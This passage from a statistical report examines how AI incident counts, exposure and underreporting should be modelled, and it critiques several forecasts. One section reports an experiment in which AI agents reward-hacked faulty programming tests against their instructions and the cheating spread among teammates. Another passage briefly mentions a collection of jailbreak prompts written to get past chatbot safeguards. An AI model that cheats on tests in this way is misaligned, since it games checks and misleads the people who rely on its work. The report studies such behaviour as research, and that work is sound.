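Trout and colleagues take the falling ratio as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per use, but the ratio also depends on the probability that an incident is recorded. They suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become routine, and that it outweighs the effect of rising public attention. That would lower the ratio without any gain in safety. Leaving out one series at a time doesn't test for this, because underreporting may affect several series at once. To explain the whole 80 percent decline, the share of incidents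 recorded would have to fall to a fifth of its 2023 level in two years. A drop that large seems unlikely, so some improvement per use is plausible, but the 80 percent figure is a poor estimate of it.

### Adjusting for media attention

Removing the effect of attention from incident counts requires a measure of attention over time. Abraham and colleagues used Google Trends scores for the word "deepfake", which measure search interest from 0 to 100. Their regression predicts the monthly number of deepfake incidents from search interest, exposure and time. A rise of one standard deviation in search interest, about 24 points, was associated with 88 percent more recorded incidents. The estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.121). Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from 15 percent fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the data barely determine how large the adjustment should be.

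Incidents can also cause search interest. When deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people searched for "deepfake" because of a real harm, so adjusting the series for search interest would remove part of that harm. Search interest also doesn't measure editors' work. Atherton's search through Kosovo's local press, for example, added a cluster of records that worldwide search data would not have predicted.

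When no adjustment is convincing, an analyst can calculate how much a change in recording could explain. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounding the true trend, with bounds that widen as the unreported share grows. If we know only that between 5 and 10 percent of harms reached the database each year, a rise from 10 records to 20 could reflect anything from no change in harm to a fourfold increase.

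The same paper suggests the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain an association entirely. For a doubling, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4, so intense press coverage would have to be 3.4 times as common in the later period and make recording 3.4 times as likely. This can be too reassuring for a trend over time, because if intense coverage was absent in the earlier period and constant in the later one, it only has to double the chance of recording.

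### A check against mandatory reports

California's collision reports allow a direct test, because companies must file them even when the press doesn't cover the collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's records of self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 months, although the dates span 74.) The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12. Shifting the database series by two months to allow for late reporting raised it only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

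They also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from how health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from no known cases, through rare occurrence and rapid expansion, to a high steady level ("endemic"), then to lower levels once safeguards work. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

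The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state reports, which had numbered six to eight a month, dropped to almost none. The database series rose slightly over the following months because the press was covering the story.

Some mismatch would appear even if the database were a random sample. If it held a random 6 percent of California's collisions, and the collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, the expected correlation would be only about 0.37, because such small monthly samples are mostly noise. The sources also cover different events. The state reports include minor scrapes in California, while the database includes crashes elsewhere and ones involving Tesla's driver-assistance features. The comparison is therefore good evidence that media-based records don't track month-to-month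 changes in collisions. It is weaker evidence about trends over several years, or about the most serious crashes, which the press rarely misses.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical processing is not enough and that experts should judge the phase. To demonstrate this, they read the database's reports and picked out three turning points: the first collision involving a Waymo car in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the state data, but the test was not blind because the team already knew the industry's history. The turning points also mark changes in how much the companies were driving, so they are little help in estimating harm per mile.

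### Deepfakes without a denominator

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars as a proxy for exposure. Users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, star projects to bookmark them or show approval. The researchers added up the stars of eight tools for swapping faces or cloning voices, halving each star's weight every 24 months to account for tools becoming outdated. After adjusting 296 deepfake incidents for this index and for search interest, they looked for sudden shifts in what remained.

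They found a lasting change in March 2022. Before then, the adjusted series was mostly below its average. From then until the data end in September 2025, a span of 43 months, it averaged 0.43 standard deviations above. The unadjusted count did not surge until 2023. They describe the change as an irreversible move from dormancy to an endemic level of harm.

A star is a poor measure of use. Someone can star a tool and never run it, or use it daily without an account. The index leaves out commercial apps and closed AI models. It covers eight tools that were the leading ones in December 2025, so it may miss tools that were popular earlier and then faded. Abraham and colleagues also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, which limits the growth in exposure to a factor of ten, however fast the stars accumulated.

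The date of the shift depends on the settings. In a separate check, a half-life of 6 or 12 months put the main break in February 2022, and 24 months put it in September 2021. When the algorithm divided the series more finely, the adjusted level was far below average from July 2020 to September 2021, close to average until December 2022, and clearly above average only from January 2023. The January 2023 date fits the history of the software better. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, but in their own list of tools they say Roop set off a "2023 viral explosion".

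The end of the series is just as sensitive. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. The finer division still puts the adjusted level for those months almost back at its average, because the star index had grown so much. The paper calls it an open question whether the risk had really returned to normal.

The regression also includes a curve for change over time, so the adjusted series shows how far incidents departed from a smooth upward trend, not how much harm occurred per unit of exposure. The data support a large rise in recorded deepfake incidents, beginning somewhere between late 2021 and early 2023, but they don't show whether the average deepfake tool or user became more harmful.

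### Harmful chatbot conversations

Mengesha and colleagues use whatever public figures they can find to estimate harm and exposure separately, rather than using incident counts as the main measure. They compare two periods to see whether exposure rose and whether harm per unit of exposure rose, which gives four possible trajectories.

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
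|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence is not enough to determine both directions, the case is "unclassifiable". Total harm can still grow on a "mitigating" trajectory, because exposure may rise faster than harm per unit of exposure falls.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These conversations are the exposure. A conversation counts as a harm if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Incident databases are almost useless for counting harmful conversations. A language model found eight matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and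 three for 2025.

They started instead from ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 percent are in the United States. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic gives 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share throughout the period gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

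To estimate how many conversations were harmful, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's test results for successive default models. They assumed that 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. These assumptions give 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harmful share fell from 60 percent to 33 percent, about 0.56 of its 2024 level. They classify the trajectory as mitigating.

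Total harm appears to have more than doubled and then fallen below its 2024 level within 2025, a year for which the method's annual totals show only a rise. Reworking the figures by month, assuming steady growth in users, gives about 460,000 harmful conversations a month from January to July and about 120,000 a month from October to December, compared with a monthly average of 200,000 in 2024.

OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The true number of harmful conversations could therefore be far below 4 million. If the tests exaggerate the failure rate by the same factor for every model, the ratio of 0.56 still holds. The 0.15 percent also cancels out of the ratio if it was the same in both years. OpenAI published that percentage only in October 2025 and says such estimates may change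 materially.

The ratio depends mostly on how much the models improved, and OpenAI's measurements of that differ. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the failure rate fell from 60 to 8 percent, a reduction of 87 percent. On OpenAI's automated test, the share of compliant responses rose from 77 percent for the August version of GPT-5 to 91 percent for the October version, which leaves a failure rate of 9 percent, close to the assumed 8 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two other self-harm tests, in which failures fell by a little under half between the same versions. Clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, an older model. If the failure rate had fallen by only 52 percent, harm per conversation in 2025 would have been between 0.7 and 0.8 of its 2024 level, depending on when the improvement came.

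The estimate also treats every chatbot as if it behaved like ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80 to about 60 percent over the two years. Many of the suicides in the news involved teenagers, who often use companion apps such as Character.AI. These apps play a character and tend to agree with the user, and their failure rates could be quite different from ChatGPT's.

Mengesha and colleagues expressed uncertainty as a factor by which each estimate could be too high or too low. They chose a factor of 1.5 for exposure and 2 for harm, so the 4 million harmful conversations could be anywhere from 2 to 8 million. They then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6 percent were mitigating, 31.6 percent were unclassifiable and 9.8 percent were escalating.

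The 58.6 percent is lower than the chance that harm per conversation fell. With the same ranges, harm per conversation falls by more than 5 percent in about 82 percent of the draws and rises by more than 5 percent in about 14 percent. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately use a cautious rule that caps what the method may classify at the difference between these two figures, roughly 69 percent, and labels the rest unclassifiable.

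The ranges are rough judgments. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although both estimates use the same user numbers. An error in those numbers would cancel out of the ratio, so the independent draws overstate that source of uncertainty. The factor of 2 has to cover everything else, including the failure rates, which could be wrong by more than that. Harm per conversation probably fell during 2025, since all of OpenAI's measurements point to a decrease, but the size of the fall is poorly known.

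### Why attacks and fraud resist the method

The chatbot estimate works because a company can count its own users. For attacks, the relevant exposure is the number of attempts, including those nobody noticed. That number is hard to count because criminals don't publish how often they attack, and targets rarely report failed attempts.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, using annual reports from the telecommunications company Verizon, but left the case unclassified. Confirmed data breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 between the two periods, but those at firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. In most cases Verizon did not know the size of the firm, and the organisations that supply its data change every year. Nearly all the recorded incidents at large firms were successful breaches, which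 suggests that Verizon did not hear about failed attacks. No source recorded whether the attackers had used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks involved it.

Deepfake investment scams have the same problem. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, a factor of 1.5. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI had no comparable section on AI the year before. Older surveys suggest that about 5 percent of fraud victims complain to an authority or consumer body.

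The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. The number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, has hardly changed since 2023, so harm per potential target rose by half. But if scam attempts quadrupled, as one count of deepfakes detected worldwide did between 2023 and 2024, harm per attempt fell by more than 60 percent. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts probably did grow faster than losses, but they lacked good enough data to settle it.

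Dividing fraud incidents by attempts can mislead even when every attempt is counted. AI makes scam messages easier to send, so a scammer may send ten times as many, succeed less often with each one, and still rob more people. The rate per attempt would fall, which looks like an improvement, even though better AI caused the extra attempts. An analyst who wants to know how capability changes the total harm from fraud should therefore track the number of victims per person in the population, and treat the increase in attempts as one of the ways AI raises that number.

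## Rising rates fitted to public incident counts

Most published estimates of the trend in AI incidents fit a growth curve directly to the number of records, without correcting for use or reporting. The curve forecasts how many incidents a database will record, which can still help a regulator plan staffing. The basic fit is simple enough to do by hand.

### The log-linear model

The usual model for a rising rate is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process whose intensity grows exponentially:

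λ(t) = exp(a + bt)

Statisticians call the model log-linear because the logarithm of this intensity is the straight line a + bt. The exponential keeps the intensity positive for any a and b. Each year the intensity is multiplied by exp(b), so b sets the growth rate. The constant-rate model is the special case where b is zero, which an analyst can test against the data.

The expected count for the year from t = i to t = i + 1 is the area under this curve:

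μᵢ = exp(a + bi) × (exp(b) − 1) / b

The last factor is the same every year, so the expected annual counts also grow by a factor of exp(b). If m is the first year's expected count and r is exp(b), the expected counts are m, mr, mr² and so on.

To choose m and r, an analyst maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the counts that actually occurred. In a Poisson process the counts for separate years are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add up:

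ln L = Σ [yᵢ ln μᵢ − μᵢ − ln(yᵢ!)]

Here yᵢ is the recorded count for year i. The last term does not depend on m or r, so it does not affect the fit.

### Fitting three annual counts

Stanford HAI's counts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are 149, 233 and 362, which add up to 744. Multiplying each count by the number of years since 2023 gives 0 × 149 + 1 × 233 + 2 × 362 = 957. Apart from the constant term, the log-likelihood is then

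ln L = 744 ln m + 957 ln r − m(1 + r + r²)

At the maximum, the slopes with respect to m and r are both zero, which requires m(1 + r + r²) = 744 and m(r + 2r²) = 957, respectively. Dividing the second equation by the first removes m and leaves a quadratic in r, whose positive solution is r ≈ 1.558.

Recorded incidents therefore grew by about 56 percent a year, with b ≈ 0.443. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, or about 1.6 years. The fitted count for 2023 is 149.2, and multiplying it by r three times gives a forecast of about 564 for 2026. The constant-rate model forecasts 248, the average of the three counts.

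| | Recorded | Constant rate | Log-linear | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 248 | 149 | 145 |
| 2024 | 233 | 248 | 233 | 248 |
| 2025 | 362 | 248 | 362 | 351 |
| 2026 | | 248 | 564 | 455 |
| 2030 | | 248 | 3,325 | 868 |

A chi-square test measures how badly the constant rate fits. For each year, the analyst squares the gap between the recorded and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The three results add up to about 93. With three counts and one fitted parameter, the test has 2 degrees of freedom. If the rate were constant, the total would exceed 6 only 5 percent of the time, and the probability of a total as high as 93 would be less than one in a billion billion.

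The log-linear curve passes within one incident of every count, but this is partly luck. Poisson counts of this size typically differ from their expected values by 12 to 19, and if the model were exactly right, a fit this close would occur only about 3 percent of the time. Three points are also too few to establish that growth is exponential. A straight line that adds about 103 incidents a year fits acceptably too (chi-square about 1.4 on 1 degree of freedom). The two projections differ by about 110 incidents in 2026 and by a factor of almost four in 2030.

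Even if growth is exponential, its rate is uncertain. The standard error of b is about 0.047, so the 95 percent range for annual growth is 42 to 71 percent. Adding Poisson variation gives a 2026 forecast of between about 465 and 685 incidents.

### The 2026 count so far

The front page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1828 in mid-November 2026. Incident numbers had risen by 467 since the end of January, but many of those records describe events from earlier years. Atherton's roundups give the dates needed to estimate how many describe events from 2026.

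The count of 2026 incidents in mid-November was between about 300 and 350, if 61 to 86 percent of the 210 records that editors have added since the end of July are from 2026. The lower percentage comes from Atherton's roundup for May to July, in which 91 of the 148 records have 2026 dates. The share dated to the current year tends to rise as the year goes on, so the higher percentage comes from Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, in which 86 percent of the records that predate January were from 2025. The rest of the count consists of 13 records from January, the 91 from the May to July roundup, and about 67 from February to April, estimated by applying the 61 percent share to that period's 109 records.

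The constant-rate forecast of 248 is therefore already too low, with six weeks of the year left. The log-linear forecast looks too high, given that editors have added about 60 records a month since July. At that pace, the database would contain about 355 to 430 incidents from 2026 by the end of December. Even if every record added since July concerned a 2026 event, the total would reach only about 470, at the bottom of that forecast's range.

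Incidents recorded late will keep raising the 2026 count, which might come close to 564 by mid-2027. But a fair test would compare that count with a forecast fitted to earlier years' counts taken after the same delay, and that forecast would be higher.

The Atherton roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new records, about 34 a month, and the pace has since risen by nearly 80 percent. Yet the estimated year-end count for 2026 is at most about a fifth higher than the 362 for 2025, so editors have evidently spent more of their effort on older incidents. Growth therefore appears to be speeding up when measured by record numbers but slowing down when measured by incident dates.

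### What the rejected constant rate shows

The chi-square test uses only the number of records, so it can't show more than a rise in recorded incidents. In the log-linear model, b is the sum of the growth rates of exposure, harm per unit of exposure, and the share of harms recorded. If use doubled every year, its growth rate was ln 2, or 0.693. If the share of harms recorded also stayed the same, the growth rate of harm per use was 0.443 − 0.693 = −0.25, a fall of about 22 percent a year.

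News coverage of AI has also grown, which may have raised the share of incidents that get recorded. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders, so their incident counts don't depend on press coverage. Stanford HAI reports that 8 percent of organisations had AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. This suggests that incidents really did increase at some companies, but the survey doesn't adjust for how much each company uses AI. Companies that used AI more would report more incidents even if the rate per use stayed the same. Respondents may also have become better at noticing incidents.

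### When incidents come in clusters

The range of 465 to 685 is too narrow because incidents often cluster.

Some clusters arise because people copy a method that works, so one event can raise the rate of later ones. Atherton describes a standard scam in which a fake video of a public figure promotes an investment, the video spreads on a social network, and the victim ends up on a payment page. His November to January roundup has five records of scams that impersonate Elon Musk, and seven school cases involving sexualised deepfakes of pupils or similar images.

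Other clusters have a common cause. Waymo's robotaxis run closely related software, so one fault can appear in many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars allegedly contributed to gridlock across the city. Waymo cars also reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, which the database counts as a single incident. One car's mistake need not cause the next in either case. As more people rely on a few AI models, a single flaw could more often cause many harms at once.

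Editors' searches also create clusters. Fifteen of the 148 records from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, after Atherton searched its local press. In the previous three months, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sources across the Balkans. Nine of that period's 22 records of consumer scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Several of the nine dated from 2023 or 2024, so the search raised the counts for past years as well as the number of new records.

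The OECD's automated monitor has no editors who decide to research a country, but press interest still rises and falls. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's events into 14 themes. Some themes grew as a share of total coverage, some shrank, and others were covered intermittently. A Poisson model with one smooth trend would treat an intermittent burst as a large random error.

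### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Researchers can rarely tell from database records whether one incident caused another, but they can test this experimentally by exposing some AI agents to a failure and not others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code only to pass the test, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is graded).

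When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9 to 86 percent.

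To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents gave no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. If the cheats were independent events, as a Poisson process requires, the two shares would be about equal.

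Imitation may not explain the whole gap between 44 and 2 percent, because neighbours could also share other influences. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14 percent of the time, while none cheated when the file was empty. The strongest evidence for contagion comes from the experiments in which Vaid changed only the file's contents.

Vaid's results also include failures with a common cause. In the first round of one team experiment, 33 percent of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. An incident database would show a burst of failures whether they spread between agents or had a common cause.

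Catching a failure did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the file still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The strength of contagion therefore depends on safeguards and, like the incident rate, can change over time.

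Contagion also differs between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results show that contagion can happen, but not how often one real incident leads to another. Atherton put only 11 of the 148 records from May to July 2026 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, so contagion among agents probably explains little of the clustering in today's counts. It could explain more if companies come to rely on large teams of agents that share their work.

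### Models that allow for clusters

The negative binomial model is the most common repair for overdispersion. It keeps the trend but multiplies each year's expected count by a random factor with an average of 1, drawn from a gamma distribution. The factor can stand for anything that raises or lowers the whole year's count, such as an election or an editor's research project. If the expected count is μ and the random factor has variance α, the count has variance

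μ + αμ²

If the factor has a standard deviation of 15 percent, α is 0.0225. For an expected count of 564, the count's standard deviation then rises from 24 under the Poisson model to 88.

An analyst can't estimate α reliably from the three annual counts. The log-linear curve fits them too closely to show any overdispersion, but only one degree of freedom is left to detect it. Estimating α would require monthly or weekly counts, with the newest ones corrected for reporting delay.

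A negative binomial model makes counts more variable without explaining why. Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, let each event raise the intensity for a while:

λ(t) = ν(t) + n × Σ g(t − tᵢ)

The sum covers all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The background intensity ν(t) is the rate of events that no earlier event triggered. The function g spreads the extra risk from each event over the following days or weeks. Its total area is 1, so n is the average number of events that one event triggers directly. Those events trigger others in turn, and the average size of a cluster, including the first event, is 1 + n + n² + …, which equals 1/(1 − n) if n is below 1. If n is 1 or more, a cluster can grow without limit.

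For a constant background and a period much longer than a typical cluster, the variance of the count is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. If n is 0.5, clusters contain two incidents on average and the variance is four times the Poisson value, so every standard error in the log-linear fit doubles. The range for annual growth widens to between 30 and 87 percent, and the forecast range for 2026 to between about 385 and 830. The estimated year-end count of 355 to 430 would overlap with that forecast range, so the apparent slowdown could be ordinary variation in a clustered series.

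Clustering is much less likely to reconcile these counts with a constant rate. The variance would have to be more than 15 times the mean to bring the chi-square total of 93 below the 5 percent threshold. That requires an n of about 0.75, which means a typical cluster would have four separate records. Four seems too many, because editors already group closely related harms.

A change in n over time could produce a trend, though. If the background intensity stayed constant, a rise in n from 0.5 to 0.68 would increase the total by 56 percent. Annual counts can't distinguish this from growth in the background intensity, but the best response may depend on which is happening. If n is rising, it may help most to stop copying, for example by removing a scam template quickly or fixing a flaw before others exploit it.

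Fitting a self-exciting model requires accurate dates, which the AI Incident Database often lacks. In the May to July roundup, three unrelated incidents are dated 1 May 2025: a network of YouTube videos about Alberta's secession, a deepfake of a company's chief executive, and a stalking case involving ChatGPT. The editors probably knew only the month or the approximate period. In a self-exciting model, such shared dates could look like contagion. So could a burst of harms from one faulty software update, unless the analyst includes the update as a separate cause.

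### The hackathon forecast

A team at a 2025 forecasting hackathon fitted a more elaborate Poisson model to the AI Incident Database. The model's trend could change slope at 2021, when counts began to rise faster, and recent years had more weight. The team ran simulations with a negative binomial model to get uncertainty ranges, and also estimated how each year's total would divide among seven types of risk.

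The team back-tested the model on 2022 to 2024, each time using only data from earlier years. It forecast 91, 120 and 204 incidents, against recorded counts of 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage came entirely from 2024.

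The tests also used some hindsight. The model included the break at 2021 in every test, although someone forecasting 2022 would have had at most one year of data after it. The team then adjusted the width of the 90 percent ranges until they covered all three test years, so that coverage is not an independent check.

The model projected about 1,900 incidents for 2030, with a 90 percent range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team described this as a 6- to 11-fold rise in five years, but they calculated it from their 2024 total of 215, so the period is six years. Measured from the model's median forecast of 302 for 2025, the five-year rise is about 4- to 8-fold.

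Stanford later counted 362 incidents for 2025, so the model's forecast of 302 was about 17 percent too low. The model had also forecast too few incidents in all three back-tests. Its median forecast for 2026 is 438, slightly above the estimated year-end count of 355 to 430. The log-linear forecast of 564 is much further above that range.

Part of the error for 2025 came from the copy of the database the team used. The simple log-linear model, fitted to the team's counts of 98, 149 and 215, gives 319 for 2025. Replacing the team's 215 for 2024 with Stanford's 233 adds 18 incidents and raises the 2025 forecast by 40 to 359, almost exactly the recorded 362. That close match was a poor guide to the method's accuracy in 2026, so a comparison with forecasts based on training compute needs more than one year of accurate forecasts.

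### The OECD forecast

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) used the OECD monitor's incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They projected the count to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which forecasts a series from its past values and gives older months progressively less weight.

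The paper presents three scenarios for the monthly incident count. With unchecked adoption of AI, the count could pass 2,500 by 2030. With moderate growth, it would reach about 1,000. Under strong regulation, it would decline after 2025 and could end below its 2024 level. Exponential smoothing uses only the past counts, so the link between each scenario and regulation is an assumption. The forecasting section includes no back-test and no probabilities for the scenarios. Since they range from a decline to a several-fold increase, almost any later count would fit one of them.

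The OECD site listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and 18,935 on 10 November, an increase of about 1,300 in eight weeks, or 700 a month. If the count was 500 a month at the start of 2025, steady exponential growth would bring it to about 640 in October 2026 if it were to reach 1,000 by 2030, and to about 890 if it were to reach 2,500. By this rough check, the recent pace is closer to the moderate scenario of 1,000 a month by 2030.

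This agreement is weak evidence because the OECD changed its classifier one month after the forecast's data ended and is relabelling older entries. The newer series, which counts only incidents, peaks at 435 a month, so the 844 events of early 2024 must have included many hazards or many events that the new method excludes. Some of the growth in the site's total may also come from changes to older entries.

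A smooth projection can also fail because a company changes its product. Cebrian and colleagues describe a set of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The number of prompts grew until OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, then fell. A curve fitted to the months before June would have missed the decline, and the OECD projection cannot account for similar updates before 2030. To score that projection properly, an analyst would need to refit it to the relabelled counts up to October 2024 and compare it with later months classified the same way.

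## Reliability growth models and data from self-driving cars

Smooth growth curves leave out repairs such as OpenAI's update to ChatGPT. Engineers account for repairs with reliability growth models, which describe how a system's failure rate falls as people find and fix its faults. Fitting such a model requires a record of one system's failures and of how much people used it. Among AI products, self-driving cars come closest to having such a record.

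### How repairs lower a failure rate

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and each causes a failure about once in every 100 hours of use. The program then fails about once an hour. If its developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, each repair lowers the failure rate by 0.01 failures per hour, so 50 repairs halve it. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) describes an early model by Jelinski and Moranda that works this way. It assumes "perfect debugging", in which each repair removes one fault and adds none.

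Real faults differ in how often they cause failures. On the first day, testers will probably find a fault that causes a failure every ten hours, while one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours could stay hidden for more than a year. Later repairs therefore take more testing and reduce the failure rate less than early ones.

Time in these models should measure use, because a fault that nobody triggers causes no failures. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) notes that failure counts generally follow an S-shaped curve when analysts use calendar time instead of running time. A likely reason is that hardly anyone runs the program in the first weeks of testing, so few failures appear. An analyst could mistake this for reliability.

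### Four growth models

In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted failures against operating hours on logarithmic scales and found that the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, and λ is a scale constant, not the intensity. Larry Crow, at the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, later turned Duane's pattern into a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model. The failure rate at time t is the slope of N(t), which is λβt^(β−1). The rate is constant if β is 1, falls as the system improves if β is below 1, and rises as the system gets worse if β is above 1.

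With λ = 10, β = 0.5 and time in hundreds of hours, testers should expect 10 failures in the first 100 hours and 20 in the first 400. Between hour 100 and hour 400, the failure rate halves from 5 to 2.5 per hundred hours. The current rate is always β times the average rate since the start, so an improving system (β < 1) has a current failure rate below its lifetime average.

The Goel-Okumoto model starts from a fixed expected number of faults, a. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) derives it from one equation, in which the failure rate is proportional to the faults not yet found:

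dN/dt = b(a − N)

The solution is N(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)). The failure rate falls by the same percentage in every period, and the expected total never exceeds a.

In the Musa-Okumoto model, the failure rate falls by the same percentage with every failure. As failures become rarer, so do repairs, and the failure rate falls more slowly. The expected number of failures grows logarithmically with time, without limit.

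The Gompertz model has a third parameter, which allows an S-shaped curve. If k in the table is below about 0.37, the failure rate rises at first and then falls.

| Model | Expected failures by time t | Failure rate at time t | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (Duane, Crow-AMSAA) | λt^β | λβt^(β−1) | No limit |
| Goel-Okumoto | a(1 − exp(−bt)) | ab × exp(−bt) | a |
| Musa-Okumoto | ln(1 + rθt) / θ | r / (1 + rθt) | No limit |
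| Gompertz | a(k^(b^t) − k), with b and k between 0 and 1 | a × ln b × ln k × b^t × k^(b^t) | a(1 − k) |

The Goel-Okumoto and Gompertz models therefore imply a finite number of faults, and the other two do not. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) explains that the other two allow unlimited faults because repairs can introduce new ones. A very long list of rare faults would produce a similar curve, and this explanation may fit driving better, because cars keep encountering situations that no engineer has seen.

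Early data rarely settle which kind of model is right. If a system starts with 10 failures a month and has 5 a month after ten months, the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves can both fit those rates. They predict 72 and 69 total failures over those ten months, so the record would hardly distinguish them. By month 60, Goel-Okumoto predicts 0.16 failures a month and Musa-Okumoto predicts 1.4, about nine times as many.

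It is also uncertain whether the rate for AI approaches zero at all. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) points out that an AI algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove, and that it depends more on its surroundings than ordinary software does. The paper suggests building on a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen, which adds a Poisson process whose rate falls over time to one whose rate is constant, so the total rate levels off above zero.

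The models also treat failures as independent, although one fault can cause a chain of errors. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving simulator to study how errors pass from one stage of a car's software to the next. A noisy camera image can make the software miss a vehicle, which can then cause an error in the software's map of the surroundings. An analyst who counts these as three separate failures will overestimate the number of faults.

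What counts as a repair is also less obvious. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count retraining, revised policies and tighter limits on what the system may do as repairs. They warn that an update can damage abilities the earlier version had. In an experiment they summarise, researchers attacked an image classifier with altered pictures while retraining it, and its accuracy could fall before it recovered. They advise comparing the failure rate before and after each change rather than assuming that every change is an improvement.

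### A power law for the AI Incident Database

The power law takes only a few lines of arithmetic to apply to Stanford HAI's annual counts of 149, 233 and 362 incidents. If the clock starts in January 2023, the cumulative totals after one, two and three years are 149, 382 and 744. The exponent between two dates is

β = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(t₂/t₁)

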